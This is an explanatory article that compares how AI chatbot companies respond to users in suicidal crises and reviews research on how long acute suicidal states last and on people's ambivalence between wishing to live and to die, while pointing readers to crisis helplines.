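# How AI Models Should Respond to Short-Lived Suicidal Crises

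## Suicidal crises brought to chatbots

Some people who write to general-purpose chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini are thinking about killing themselves. These chatbots answer at any hour and cost little or nothing, though they were not designed as crisis services. People also tell them things they have told no one else. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) reported on a 29-year-old woman who, before she died, had confided her suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT but not to her therapist, parents or best friend.

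Anyone having suicidal thoughts can reach a trained person right away by calling or texting 988 in the United States and Canada, or by contacting Samaritans in the United Kingdom. The Find A Helpline directory lists services in many other countries.

Search engines addressed a simpler version of this problem more than a decade ago by showing a crisis line's number. The number alone is less adequate for a chatbot, because the person can send another message after seeing it and the chatbot has to answer. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, also points out that people form continuing bonds with chatbots and write to them before, during and after a crisis.

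### Terms

An invented exchange will help explain the terms. A user who has felt low for months writes at one in the morning that tonight is far worse than usual and that they want to be dead. The chatbot asks whether they are thinking of killing themselves. The user says yes, but that they don't know whether they would really do it and that they keep thinking about their sister.

Suicidal thoughts, which clinicians call suicidal ideation, range from passive (wishing to be dead) to active (thinking of killing oneself). This user has reported both. Suicidal desire is how much a person wants to kill themselves at a given moment. Suicidal intent is how far they expect to act on that desire, and this user is unsure whether they will. A plan is a more or less definite idea of how or when to act. The user has not mentioned one, but the chatbot has not asked. A person makes a suicide attempt when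 they try to injure themselves with at least some intention of dying. Clinicians call self-injury without that intention non-suicidal self-injury. It is a different behavior, but the two often occur in the same people, and companies tend to handle them with the same safeguards.

The words "far worse than usual" suggest an acute suicidal state, in which the wish or intention to kill oneself is sharply above the person's usual level. The mention of the sister suggests ambivalence, which means wishing both to die and to live, in changing proportions. Researchers who study how fast such states change use two more terms. The decision-to-attempt interval is the time between deciding on suicide and attempting it, but some studies count from the first suicidal thought of the current episode, which makes their figures hard to compare. Ecological momentary assessment uses short, repeated phone questionnaires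 that people answer while a state lasts instead of recalling it weeks later.

The remaining terms describe what a helper can do. A referral points the person to human help, such as a crisis line, an emergency service, a clinician or a friend. In a warm handoff, the first helper stays until the next one has made contact. A hard stop is a reply that gives a crisis number or link and ends or refuses the conversation. One sample reply in the primer is an apology, a refusal and a link to a suicide prevention association. De-escalation means reducing distress and the pressure to act during a conversation. Means safety means putting time or distance between a person in crisis and anything they could use to harm themselves.

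A safety plan is a short written list of warning signs, coping steps, people to contact and ways to make the surroundings safer. Saltz and Leibowicz note that telling someone to call 988 is not a safety plan. *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude*, Anthropic's help page for users, advises people to write the plan when they feel a little steadier, and to contact a helpline if the crisis is happening now.

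According to Saltz and Leibowicz, suicidal desire and intent can shift within a single conversation, as people move toward crisis and back toward stability. Clinicians, they write, cannot predict with any certainty who will make an attempt. They quote Robert Litman, co-founder of the first suicide prevention center, who estimated that three or four of every hundred people at high risk will die by suicide over the next couple of years. A chatbot usually has less information than a clinician. The strongest predictor is a past attempt or past self-injury, and most AI systems have no access to that history.

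### How many people

Most discussion relies on an estimate from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) that around 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, according to KGO-TV's *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly*, so this is roughly 1.2 million people a week. OpenAI also estimated that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal ideation or intent. The two percentages should not be compared, because the standard for messages is looser than the one for users.

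The estimate is less certain than its two decimal places suggest. OpenAI detects these conversations automatically, and any such system has to balance precision (the share of flagged conversations that are real cases) against recall (the share of real cases that it flags). When real cases are rare, even a low error rate can make a large share of the flags wrong. Suppose, with made-up error rates, that 1,500 of every million users show these signs, and that the system catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging one in a thousand of everybody else. It would flag 1,350 people correctly and about 1,000 by mistake. The count also misses people who hide how they feel. OpenAI warned that its estimates might change significantly and that later measurements might not be comparable with these.

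No newer share seems to have replaced OpenAI's from October 2025. In September 2026, NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) still relied on that data for its figure of more than a million weekly users who discuss suicide and self-harm with ChatGPT. Multiplying the old share by a current user count would be a guess, because it assumes that the mix of users and their habits haven't changed in a year. NPR's wording is also much broader than OpenAI's, which covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, so the number who discuss suicide at all is presumably larger. OpenAI did not estimate how many of these people were in an acute state when they wrote. Even if its figure were three times too high, about 400,000 people a week would still show such signs on one company's product.

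For *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health*, McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2026) surveyed a nationally representative sample of Americans aged 12 to 21 in November 2025. They found that 19.2%, or about 8.2 million people, had used a chatbot for mental health advice (summarized in the Center for Deployment Psychology's *By the Numbers*, 2026). Of those, 42.8% did so at least monthly and 91.7% rated the advice somewhat or very helpful. Mental health advice covers far more than suicidal crises, and a user's rating of advice is weak evidence that it was good. It matters more here that most of the adolescents had not disclosed this use, because the chatbot may be the only place where some of them have put their problem into words.

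### Model, product and policy

What happens after someone in a suicidal crisis writes to a chatbot depends on decisions the company makes at three levels, which Saltz and Leibowicz call the model, product and policy layers.

The model layer produces the words of the reply, so it mainly determines whether the chatbot asks directly about suicide and whether it invites another message. In December 2025, Anthropic described two ways it shapes Claude's replies. The first is the system prompt, instructions that Claude receives before each conversation begins, which include guidance on sensitive subjects. The second is reinforcement learning, which trains the model by rewarding appropriate answers. Anthropic defines what is appropriate partly from people's feedback and partly from its own thinking about Claude's character.

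The product layer is everything around the model's words, including banners, call buttons, alerts and age settings. On Claude.ai, a small separate AI model called a classifier scans conversations and shows a banner with helplines when it detects possible suicidal thoughts, whether real or fictional. Because the banner and the reply come from different systems, the model may give a crisis number when no banner has appeared, or answer as usual beneath one. Classifiers also miss some cases. OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that its own sometimes underestimated how severe a message was and let through content they should have blocked.

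Small design choices in this layer can matter a lot when a crisis is short. Anthropic explains that after a user has seen Claude's banner, it will not appear again for about two hours. Someone whose acute state lasts one hour would therefore see it once, perhaps before the worst point, and would then have to rely on the model's words or look up a helpline themselves.

The policy layer is the company's rules for its staff and automated reviews, which determine who looks at a flagged conversation, how quickly, and whether anyone outside the company is told. Anthropic has published a written protocol for expressions of suicidal thoughts. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it was not referring self-harm cases to law enforcement, out of respect for users' privacy. A company may also have too few human reviewers. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help*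 describes a tiny group of reviewers who could not keep up with the disturbing messages they had to look through.

Comparisons between chatbots often fail to separate these layers. A researcher who sends test messages directly to a model, outside the company's app, can assess the model's replies but not the banner or the reviewers. People who use another company's app built on the same model may also lack these safeguards, since that company may not have added its own.

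### How the companies' approaches differed

Saltz and Leibowicz compared six companies as of February 2026. They did not mean the comparison as a ranking, and they based it mostly on what the companies had published rather than on how their chatbots behaved.

| Company (product) | Main approach to suicide and self-harm, February 2026 | Provision for young users |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (ChatGPT) | Empathic replies, grounding exercises, direction to crisis lines and professional care | Teen protections |
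| Anthropic (Claude) | Classifier that triggers a crisis banner; work to stop the model agreeing with a user's hopeless thoughts | Adults only |
| Google (Gemini) | Redirection to crisis resources, without continuing, when a prompt looks highly likely to concern self-harm | Parental controls |
| Meta (Llama) | A safety classifier and other tools that outside developers can switch on or leave off | A separate teen safety approach |
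| xAI (Grok) | Ban on promoting self-harm; crisis resources, reportedly inconsistent | Minimum age of 13; a mode for children |
| DeepSeek | No mention of the subject in its terms of use | Reference to each country's age laws |

Most of the companies offered crisis resources in some form, but they differed in what came next. Google's stated policy was to all but end the conversation there, while OpenAI had ChatGPT keep talking and use techniques from therapy, such as grounding, in which a distressed person focuses on things they can see, hear and touch. As far as Saltz and Leibowicz knew, no company called the police over a suicide risk or connected the user directly to a human.

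Some of this is already out of date. On April 7, 2026, Jones Bell and Richardson (2026), in *An update on our mental health work*, announced a "one-touch" panel in Gemini that lets users call, text or chat with a crisis line. The panel stays visible for the rest of the conversation, so Google now expects the conversation to continue after it appears.

OpenAI made its largest change in the policy layer. *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) described an optional system that alerts a person the user has named in advance. A week later, *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) described safety summaries, which are short factual notes that carry warning signs from one conversation into the next. OpenAI keeps these notes for a limited time. Without them, if a user described a crisis in one chat and opened a new one ten minutes later, ChatGPT could treat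 the next message as an ordinary question from someone with no history of crisis.

ChatGPT's record with teenagers is mixed. In August 2026, OpenAI began moving anyone it estimates to be under 18 into a version with stronger protections (*Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, 2026). In October, *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covered a report that the alerts meant for parents had not reached them.

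Anthropic has added a safety-plan tool that the primer does not list. It comes from the nonprofit Koko and takes about five minutes. Common Sense Media (2026), a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, tested Claude with accounts posing as 13- to 17-year-olds. Its testers could call or text 988 from inside the product, and Claude kept to its crisis response when they pushed back or tried to change the subject.

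### The next minutes and hours

Acute suicidal states often last minutes to hours, and most people in them are thought to want both to die and to live. If both claims are true, the user in the invented exchange is in a dangerous period that will probably pass, and has not fully decided to die.

One position is that a chatbot should give the crisis line in its first reply and leave the rest to trained people. Another is that it should stay in the conversation until a human has made contact with the user. A third is that it should help the user put off any action and keep away from anything dangerous until the crisis eases. A fourth is that someone else, such as a relative, a friend or an emergency service, should be alerted even if the user contacts nobody.

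A chatbot can give a phone number and ask a question in the same reply, but while a person is typing to it, they are not talking to a counselor. Yet some users do not want a referral and prefer talking to AI, which Partnership on AI's *How AI Companies are Handling Suicide and Self-Harm Today* lists as an unsolved problem. Alerts can also reduce trust. Saltz and Leibowicz report that many people already avoid disclosing suicidal thoughts because they fear involuntary hospitalization, and a user who expects the chatbot to trigger it may never write to it.

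## How long acute suicidal states last

All four positions depend on how much time there is to help. Researchers have measured this in two ways that are easy to confuse. One is the decision-to-attempt interval, which they learn about from people who survived an attempt. The other is the length of an elevated state, which they measure by using repeated phone surveys to track how long suicidal desire or intent stays above a person's usual level.

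Suppose someone's suicidal desire climbs steeply at ten in the evening and drops back at one in the morning, and they never decide to act. Their elevated state lasted three hours, but there was no decision-to-attempt interval, so a study of attempts would not include them. Someone else may feel just as bad all evening and decide only near the end. A crisis can therefore last longer than ten minutes even if many survivors say they acted within ten minutes of deciding. And even if elevated states last an hour or two on average, a helper may have less time than that once the person has decided.

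### From the decision to the attempt

Deisenhammer, Ing and colleagues (2009), in *The Duration of the Suicidal Process*, interviewed 82 patients at a psychiatric hospital in Innsbruck, Austria, within three days of a suicide attempt. Of these patients, 47.6% said that ten minutes or less passed between their first current, persisting thought of suicide and the attempt, and 74.4% said that ten minutes or less passed between their decision and the attempt. Both figures come from the same interviews, so they differ only because the second period starts later.

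A smaller cluster of patients had been thinking about suicide for much longer, at least a day. Even patients in the fastest group were sometimes reachable, since 29 of the 39 who reported ten minutes or less had been in contact with somebody during that time, though not necessarily about suicide.

In a 2001 study, Simon and colleagues asked people who had nearly died in a suicide attempt how much time had passed between deciding and attempting. According to *When?*, a page from Harvard's suicide prevention project Means Matter, 24% said less than five minutes and another 47% said an hour or less, which leaves 29% who took more than an hour.

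Kattimani, Sarkar and colleagues, in *Duration of suicide process among suicide attempters*, found that the process lasted a median of 30 minutes among attempters in India. The middle half of the answers ranged from five minutes to two hours. The 75 people who took more than two hours were more likely than the rest to have a mood disorder and to have seen a health professional recently, and less likely to have been intoxicated. Kattimani and colleagues regard this group as the one that offers a window for intervention.

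The period before an attempt is longer when measured from the start of continuous suicidal thoughts. In *The forever decision*, Heesen, Mérelle and colleagues (2024) interviewed 27 Dutch adults who had attempted suicide in the past year. Their continuous suicidal thoughts had begun a median of two months before the attempt. Heesen and colleagues compare this with an earlier study of 30 psychiatric inpatients, in which the median was two weeks. They suspect the gap reflects who took part, because most of their own participants had answered an appeal on social media. The timing also varied widely within the Dutch group. About a quarter went through every step from suicidal thoughts to an attempt within a week, and two people did so within half an hour.

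| Study | Who answered | Count begins at | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deisenhammer and colleagues | 82 patients in Austria | First current, persisting thought | 47.6% took ten minutes or less |
| Deisenhammer and colleagues | The same 82 patients | Decision | 74.4% took ten minutes or less |
| Simon and colleagues, from Harvard's Means Matter | People who nearly died | Decision | 71% took an hour or less |
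| Kattimani and colleagues | People in India who had attempted suicide | Start of the "suicide process" | Median of 30 minutes |
| Heesen and colleagues | 27 adults in the Netherlands | Start of continuous suicidal thoughts | Median of two months |

These results can all be right because they measure different parts of the same process. They don't show how long a particular user has. When someone tells a chatbot that they want to die, the chatbot usually can't determine whether the thought began ten minutes or two months ago, or whether the person is close to a decision. It could ask, but the person may not know.

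### How long an elevated state lasts

Interviews with people who have attempted suicide reveal little about those whose suicidal desire rises and falls without an attempt. The psychologist Daniel Coppersmith pointed out in the Harvard Gazette's *Tracking rapidly changing patterns of suicidal thought* (2023) that researchers still had no good answer to how long suicidal thoughts last.

In *Mapping the timescale of suicidal thinking*, Coppersmith, Ryan and colleagues (2023) tried to measure how long suicidal states last, using ecological momentary assessment. They recruited 105 adults through Reddit and Craigslist who had all had active suicidal thoughts in the past week. About two-thirds had attempted suicide before. For 42 days, a phone app asked them to rate their current desire to kill themselves and their intent to do so, each from 0 to 10.

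The app sent ordinary surveys five times a day, at least 90 minutes apart. On up to four days a week, it followed some of these with a burst of six short surveys, ten minutes apart, to catch changes within an hour. Participants completed 20,255 surveys, slightly more than half of them from the bursts.

Coppersmith and colleagues looked at people who usually gave the same survey answer and occasionally gave a higher one. They counted each run of higher answers as an episode, which ended when the person next gave their usual answer. The median episode lasted 1.96 hours for suicidal desire and 1.09 hours for suicidal intent. Each measured time is an upper limit, because the person may have felt better before the next survey arrived. But the researchers left out episodes that ended overnight, which probably removed some of the longest. Some episodes were also much milder than an acute suicidal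 state, since an answer of 2 counted as raised for someone who usually answered 0.

The figures for severe states come from a Markov model. It sorts the answers into four levels (zero, low, moderate and severe) and estimates how quickly people move between them, accounting for the time between surveys. Those rates give the average time a person stays at each level. With all the surveys included, that was 2.83 hours for severe desire and 2.92 hours for severe intent.

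The researchers then ran the model separately on the two kinds of survey. The estimated average duration of severe desire was 1.42 hours with the ten-minute surveys and 9.5 hours with the ordinary surveys. For severe intent, the figures were 1.25 and 9.3 hours.

Much of this gap probably arises because ordinary surveys miss changes that happen between them. If someone is in a severe state at noon, feels better by two and is in a severe state again at five, surveys at noon and five would record only the two severe states. The model is designed for uneven intervals between surveys, but it can't recover a change that no survey recorded, so sparse surveys will tend to make several short crises look like one long one.

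The dense surveys may instead underestimate how long the severe state lasts. People don't use a ten-point scale perfectly consistently, and someone who answers 8 and then 7 without feeling any different is counted in the model as having left the severe state. Coppersmith and colleagues acknowledge that such measurement error may explain part of the gap. A burst also covers only an hour, so it cannot follow a longer state from beginning to end, and people completed only 35% of the burst surveys on average. The 1.42 hours is therefore an estimate based on short, incomplete observations. The researchers' summary, that elevated suicidal thinking lasts one to three hours on average, is safer to use than either extreme.

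They also conclude that raised intent fades faster than raised desire. The episode medians support this, as does another of their models, in which current intent helped predict later intent for only two to three hours, while current desire helped predict later desire for about 20 hours. But the difference doesn't seem to hold at the severe level, where the averages of 2.92 and 2.83 hours are almost the same and their margins of error overlap. The figures for severe intent also come from only 31 of the 105 participants, those who ever rated their intent at 8 or more. Six of those 31 did so only in the ten-minute surveys, so a study with ordinary surveys alone would have missed them.

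Raised suicidal desire predicted raised intent, most strongly two to three hours later, but raised intent did not predict later desire. Someone who tells a chatbot at nine in the evening that they badly want to die but won't act on it may be describing their intent correctly, yet that intent may have changed by eleven.

An earlier preprint by Coppersmith and colleagues gave somewhat different figures, with medians of 1.2 hours for episodes of raised desire and 0.82 hours for raised intent. It applied a stricter test of whose answers counted as episodic, so it included only 43 episodes of raised desire, compared with 152 in the published version. The estimated length of a typical episode therefore depends quite heavily on who counts as having episodes. The preprint also used three levels in its Markov model instead of four. Despite these differences, the contrast between dense and sparse surveys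 hardly changed, with estimates of 1.4 and 9.5 hours for severe desire in both versions.

### What an average means for one crisis

Most severe states last less than the average of 1.42 hours, because a few long ones pull the average up.

The Markov model assumes a constant exit rate, which means that a person in a severe state is equally likely to leave it in the next minute however long they have been in it. If the average duration is *m*, the share of severe states still going after a time *t* is e^(−*t*/*m*). Half of them have ended after *m* × ln 2, or about 0.69 times the average. This is about one hour with the dense figure (0.69 × 1.42 hours) and about 6.6 hours with the sparse figure (0.69 × 9.5 hours).

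| Surveys used | Average severe desire | Half have ended after | Still going after 1 hour | Still going after 3 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten minutes apart | 1.42 hours | 59 minutes | 49% | 12% |
| All surveys | 2.83 hours | 1 hour 58 minutes | 70% | 35% |
| Hours apart | 9.5 hours | 6 hours 35 minutes | 90% | 73% |

As the last column shows, the share of severe states that outlast three hours of support depends heavily on the choice of survey. It is about one in eight by the dense estimate and nearly three in four by the sparse one.

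A constant exit rate also implies that someone who has been in a severe state for two hours has the same expected time left in it as someone who entered it a minute ago. Real crises may not work like this. If a crisis becomes more likely to end the longer it lasts, the person who is two hours in can expect it to end sooner than the person who just entered it. If some people have short crises and others have long ones, a crisis that has lasted two hours is more likely to be a long one, and that person can expect to wait longer. Coppersmith and colleagues say that their models are simple and probably don't describe the process exactly, so an AI has no good basis for telling a user how much longer they will feel this way.

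Leaving the severe state doesn't mean a person has recovered. A drop in desire from 8 to 7 is enough to leave it, and the person may soon return. Someone with moderate desire had a 29% chance of being in the severe state an hour later in the dense data, and a 9.2% chance in the sparse data. A chatbot that treated the first calmer message as the end of the crisis would often be wrong.

The study also did not measure suicidal behavior, and Coppersmith and colleagues caution that nobody yet knows how these short changes relate to it. Danger plausibly falls as desire and intent fall, but their data cannot show by how much or how soon. Coppersmith told the Harvard Gazette that more research was needed before making concrete recommendations.

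### What the figures leave out

The interval studies rely on people's memories of a few minutes of extreme distress. Deisenhammer and colleagues interviewed people soon after their attempts for this reason, but they note that people may also play down or exaggerate what they did, consciously or not. The answers also look rounded. In the Indian study, the quartiles are exactly 5, 30 and 120 minutes, the sort of numbers people give when guessing.

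Some people can't say when their suicidal thoughts began. In *The characteristics of the suicide attempter according to the onset time*, Otsuka, Nakamura and colleagues (2015) examined the records of 2,818 people who came to emergency departments in Japan after an attempt. They could not establish when the thoughts had begun for almost a fifth of them, which left 2,274. If the onset is harder to establish for people in a confused or sudden crisis than for people who had been thinking about suicide for weeks, the remaining figures will make crises look longer than they are. The opposite bias is also possible.

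A more serious gap is that nobody can interview the people who died, and they may differ from survivors. In *The Duration of the Suicidal Process*, patients whose suicidal process had lasted more than ten minutes scored higher on a scale of suicidal intent than those with a shorter process, with an average of 17.2 compared with 13.1. If stronger intent makes death more likely, then slower cases are more common among deaths than among survivors, and interviews with survivors overstate how fast the process usually is.

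*When?* provides some evidence against this, because the people in Simon and colleagues' study had come close to dying and most of them still reported an hour or less. *Suicide among adults aged 30–49*, a study of 85 deaths in Hong Kong, relied instead on interviews with people who knew the deceased. According to them, 15.2% had died within 24 hours of their first suicidal thoughts, far below the survivors' figures. But relatives and friends can only date thoughts they knew about, and the question seems to be about the first suicidal thoughts the person ever had, which for many people came years before the final crisis, so the two kinds of study don't settle the matter.

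The phone studies also collect little data at night. Coppersmith and colleagues sent surveys only during each person's waking hours and left out episodes that ended overnight. Other studies stop surveying at eight or ten in the evening. Yet several of the people Heesen and colleagues interviewed said their suicidal thoughts built up during the day and were worst in the evening. The user in the invented exchange writes at one in the morning, a time this research barely covers.

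### The dispute over "impulsive" attempts

Researchers disagree about whether the short intervals mean that many attempts are impulsive, partly because they use the word "impulsive" for different things. Bagge, Littlefield and Lee, in *Correlates of proximal premeditation among recently hospitalized suicide attempters*, point out that there is no standard way to assess whether an attempt was impulsive. They distinguish between little time spent contemplating suicide beforehand, little planning, and little time between the decision and the act. An attempt can be impulsive in one of these respects and not in the others.

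Deisenhammer and colleagues gave their patients a questionnaire about how impulsive they generally were, and the scores were not associated with how long the suicidal process had lasted. A chatbot therefore can't assume that someone who seems careful and reflective will take a long time to act.

Planning is hard to measure. In a study of young people in Germany, *Prevalence, Onset, and Course of Suicidal Behavior Among Adolescents and Young Adults*, 76.5% of the attempts among those who had reported suicidal thoughts were planned, but there were only about 30 such people, so the percentage is rough. Answers also depend on how researchers ask. Millner, Lee and Nock (2015), in *Single-Item Measurement of Suicidal Behaviors*, asked 263 people who had had suicidal thoughts but had never acted on them whether they had ever made a plan to kill themselves. Of the 176 who said no, about 65% had thought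 about how they would do it, and 29% of those who answered a further question had made some preparation. A user who tells a chatbot that they have no plan may still have thought about a method or made preparations without calling that a plan.

The interviews in *The forever decision* help explain how an attempt can be both sudden and prepared. Most participants had first considered a method years before their attempt. But the final decision was often abrupt and tended to follow a particular event, such as an argument with a partner. Some called their attempt impulsive but planned. One woman had worked out what she would do long before her attempt, but she decided to go ahead only an hour before it, after a disappointment. When asked whether this was impulsive, she was unsure and thought perhaps only the timing was.

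Some researchers have proposed that suicide attempts that look unplanned can generally be explained by a plan made during an earlier crisis. In their view, the person sets the plan aside and retrieves it quickly during a later crisis, so anyone who asks only about the days before the attempt will miss the planning.

For *Rapid intensification of suicide risk preceding suicidal behavior among primary care patients*, Bryan, Allen and colleagues (2023) enrolled 2,744 patients at six US military clinics and interviewed them by phone six and twelve months later. Over the year, 52 people reported suicidal behavior, which included attempts that they or someone else had stopped. Of these, 21 said their suicidal thoughts or planning had begun on the same day as the behavior, and nine said they had begun afterwards. Bryan and colleagues describe the experience of these 30 people, 57.7% of the 52, as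 rapid intensification. The nine may have acted without any suicidal thoughts beforehand, or they may have misremembered dates from months earlier.

The 30 people in the rapid group were no more likely than the other 22 to have had suicidal thoughts or behavior in the past (70% versus 77%). If the rapid cases were explained by plans they had made earlier and set aside, the rapid group should have had the higher share. Seven people in that group denied ever having had suicidal thoughts before.

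This counts against shelving as a complete explanation, but shelving could still explain what happened for most people. In the rapid group, 70% had been suicidal before, and many of them could have been returning to an old plan. With only 52 people, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference between the groups, and more than a third of the original patients had no follow-up data.

Bryan and colleagues favor a model in which low and high risk are fairly stable, but the levels between them are not. In this model, a person who enters a middle level soon drops back or jumps to high risk, and so may never spend long enough there to notice a stage of thinking or planning. The phone data are consistent with this. In the full dataset of Coppersmith and colleagues, people spent an average of 5.84 hours at low desire and 2.83 at severe desire, but only 1.76 at moderate desire. This is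 weak support, though, because people can leave a middle level in two directions, which by itself tends to shorten stays there.

The word "impulsive" therefore describes most attempts poorly. The last stage is often very short, but for many people it follows years of suicidal thoughts, and sometimes preparation. For a minority, it seems to come with almost no warning, even to themselves. Bryan and colleagues conclude that screening everyone for suicide risk may still miss these patients. A chatbot would presumably also fail to detect the risk in a calm conversation before the crisis.

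### Longer crises and repeated ones

Most of the evidence that elevated suicidal states are short comes from online volunteers studied by Coppersmith and colleagues, who don't know whether it applies to adolescents or to adults in hospital for suicide risk. More recent studies suggest that these states are more severe and last longer in some groups.

*Suicidal Ideation After Discharge From Psychiatric Hospital* (Ryberg, Diep and colleagues, 2026) followed 36 Norwegian adults after they left a psychiatric ward, where they had been admitted for a suicide attempt or severe suicide risk. For ten days, they received five app surveys a day on how much they were thinking about taking their own life. They reported at least some suicidal thoughts in 49.2% of the completed surveys, and the average intensity did not fall over the ten days. About two-thirds of the variation in their answers came from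 lasting differences between people, and the remaining third came from changes within the same person. Eight participants never reported any suicidal thoughts.

These results are compatible with the shorter estimates. Ryberg and colleagues counted any answer above "not at all", and their surveys were hours apart, so they would have missed a sharp peak that lasted 40 minutes. But the results do show that suicidal thoughts can persist for days after a peak passes. A person in that position who is told that the feeling will soon be over could take it as proof that nobody understands.

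A German study found that suicidal thoughts fluctuated much more. In *Temporal Dynamics of Internal vs External Entrapment in Suicidal Ideation*, Wichelhaus, Schreiber and colleagues (2026) sent 91 people who were starting psychotherapy ten surveys a day for a week, 30 to 120 minutes apart. Only 15% of the variation in suicidal thoughts came from lasting differences between people, but this figure needs some caution because another sentence in the results reverses the proportions. Feeling trapped in one's own thoughts and emotions predicted an increase in suicidal thoughts by the next survey, while feeling trapped by outside circumstances took longer to show an effect. The researchers excluded anyone in an acute suicidal crisis at the start, so this is evidence about how quickly suicidal thoughts change in general, not how long the worst states last.

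Acute suicidal states may have no single typical duration. In *Digital phenotypes of real‐time suicidal ideation*, Kivelä, van der Does and colleagues (2024) surveyed 82 people four times a day for three weeks. All had active suicidal thoughts, and they fell into three groups that differed in how often the thoughts came, how intense they were and how much they varied. *Toward integrating clinical and non-clinical associates of suicidality* (2026) reports on 319 young people in Nairobi who described their suicidal thoughts from memory. The thoughts lasted one to four hours for 32.2% of them and were fleeting for 15.9%. The one-to-four-hour group roughly matches the phone estimates from the United States, but most respondents were in neither group.

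*Analyzing Trends in Suicidal Thoughts Among Patients With Psychosis in India* (Bondre, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) analyzed about 11 months of mood surveys from 14 outpatients with schizophrenia. It counted one survey per day and found that episodes lasted 2.5 days on average. Average durations have thus increased with the time between surveys, from 1.4 hours for surveys minutes apart to 9.5 hours for surveys hours apart and 2.5 days for daily surveys. The comparison is loose because the patients in India had a different illness and answered a broader question, which also covered thoughts of being better off dead. Still, a daily survey cannot detect an episode that lasts two hours, and Bondre and colleagues recommend adding bursts of frequent surveys.

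The study ran long enough to measure recurrence well. Eleven of the 14 patients had distinct episodes, with an average of 5.9 each. When the researchers filled in the missing days with a statistical model, the average rose to 12.1. Suicidal thoughts also continued to appear for about two months or more after the symptoms of psychosis began to improve.

Suicidal crises can also recur within weeks. Coppersmith and colleagues counted 152 episodes of raised desire among only 27 people, an average of between five and six each in at most six weeks. This is probably an undercount, since participants completed just 39% of the surveys on average. In the Netherlands, 23 of the 27 people whom Heesen and colleagues interviewed had attempted suicide more than once, and many expected to do so again. They described a cycle that had gone on for years. A user whose crisis eases tonight could have another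 within a week, and may well open a new conversation when it comes.

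## Ambivalence in people who are suicidal

A crisis of a few hours leaves time for a conversation, but talking can help only if some part of the person is still open to living. The American psychologist Edwin Shneidman, a founder of the modern study of suicide, thought this was nearly always true. In his account, people become suicidal to escape mental pain that feels unbearable, and the pain narrows their thinking until they can see no other way out. Many still hope to be rescued. *Ambivalence model of suicidality* (Teismann, Britton and Forkmann, 2024) quotes him as calling ambivalence a state "that occurs in almost every case of suicide".

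Teismann and his co-authors separate reasons to live, such as a daughter or a plan for next year, from reasons not to die, such as fear. Either can hold a person back from suicide. A person may want to live and want to die at the same time, or may shift from one wish to the other within a short time. A young person quoted in *An Analysis of Young Clients' Communications About Their Suicidality* texted a helpline: "I want to leave this world. But I don't want to die".

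### Measuring the two wishes

Maria Kovacs and Aaron Beck's "internal struggle" hypothesis is that suicidal behavior depends on the conflict between the wish to live and the wish to die. In 1977, they studied 106 patients in hospital after a suicide attempt, measuring the two wishes separately instead of treating them as opposite ends of one scale. According to lecture slides by Teismann (2025), *Schwierige psychiatrisch-psychotherapeutische Behandlungskonstellationen*, 53 patients had felt both wishes at the time of the attempt, 43 had felt no wish to live, and 10 had felt no wish to die. Patients whose wish to die was stronger than their wish to live had also been more intent on dying.

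Brown, Steer and colleagues (2005), in *The Internal Struggle Between the Wish to Die and the Wish to Live*, asked whether the balance also predicted later suicide. Clinicians at a psychiatric outpatient clinic in Philadelphia rated each wish as absent, weak, or moderate to strong. The researchers scored these ratings 0, 1 and 2, then subtracted the wish-to-live score from the wish-to-die score.

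| | No wish to live | Weak wish to live | Moderate to strong wish to live |
|---|---|---|---|
| No wish to die | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| Weak wish to die | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Moderate to strong wish to die | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Of 5,814 patients, 44 (0.8%) died by suicide during a median follow-up of ten years. Those who scored 2 died by suicide at 6.5 times the rate of everyone else, though with so few deaths the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 2.9 to 14.6. The score still predicted suicide after the researchers accounted for past attempts, psychiatric hospitalization, depression and several other risk factors. The rest of the questionnaire on suicidal thoughts added no statistically significant predictive value once the score was in their model.

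The score is less useful for judging one person on one night. Even at 6.5 times the usual rate, fewer than about one in twenty of the highest scorers would have died by suicide over the follow-up, and the deaths came on average four years after the interview. Because the score subtracts one wish from the other, it shows which is stronger but not how intense the conflict is. A patient who badly wants both to live and to die scores 0, and so does a patient who feels neither wish.

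A smaller study suggests that the wish to live deserves more attention than it usually gets. Bryan, Rudd and colleagues (2016), in *The ebb and flow of the wish to live*, followed 152 US soldiers for two years after a recent attempt or active suicidal thoughts. The soldiers were randomly assigned to brief cognitive behavioral therapy or usual treatment. In both groups, those who went on to attempt suicide had a weaker wish to live than those who did not. They had a stronger wish to die only in the usual-treatment group. Bryan and colleagues conclude that the absence of a wish to live is the main driver of suicidal behavior. However, *Torn between living or dying* (2024), a study of 308 psychiatric inpatients, describes earlier findings on the two wishes as mixed.

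### How common ambivalence is

The share of suicidal people who report ambivalence depends on what researchers ask. Harris, McLean and colleagues (2010), in *The internal suicide debate hypothesis*, surveyed 1,016 people online and found that 94% of the suicidal respondents had at some time debated with themselves whether to live or die. *The Psychological Pathway to Suicide Attempts* cites a sample of 888 people who had attempted suicide, 85.4% of whom had felt ambivalent about wanting to die. But when researchers ask survivors about the time of the attempt, only 41% to 50% report ambivalence, according to *Exploring the ambivalence model of suicidality among Iranian patients*.

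The claim that most people in a suicidal crisis want both to live and to die is well supported if it means at some point in the crisis. About half of those who survive an attempt wanted both at the moment they acted. Teismann and two colleagues reviewed 28 articles and found no shared definition of suicidal ambivalence, which makes these numbers less firm.

Ambivalence also doesn't mean that someone is safe. In the survey by Harris and colleagues, people who more often debated with themselves whether to live or die tended to be more suicidal, and the frequency of this debate accounted for 54% of the variation in suicidality scores.

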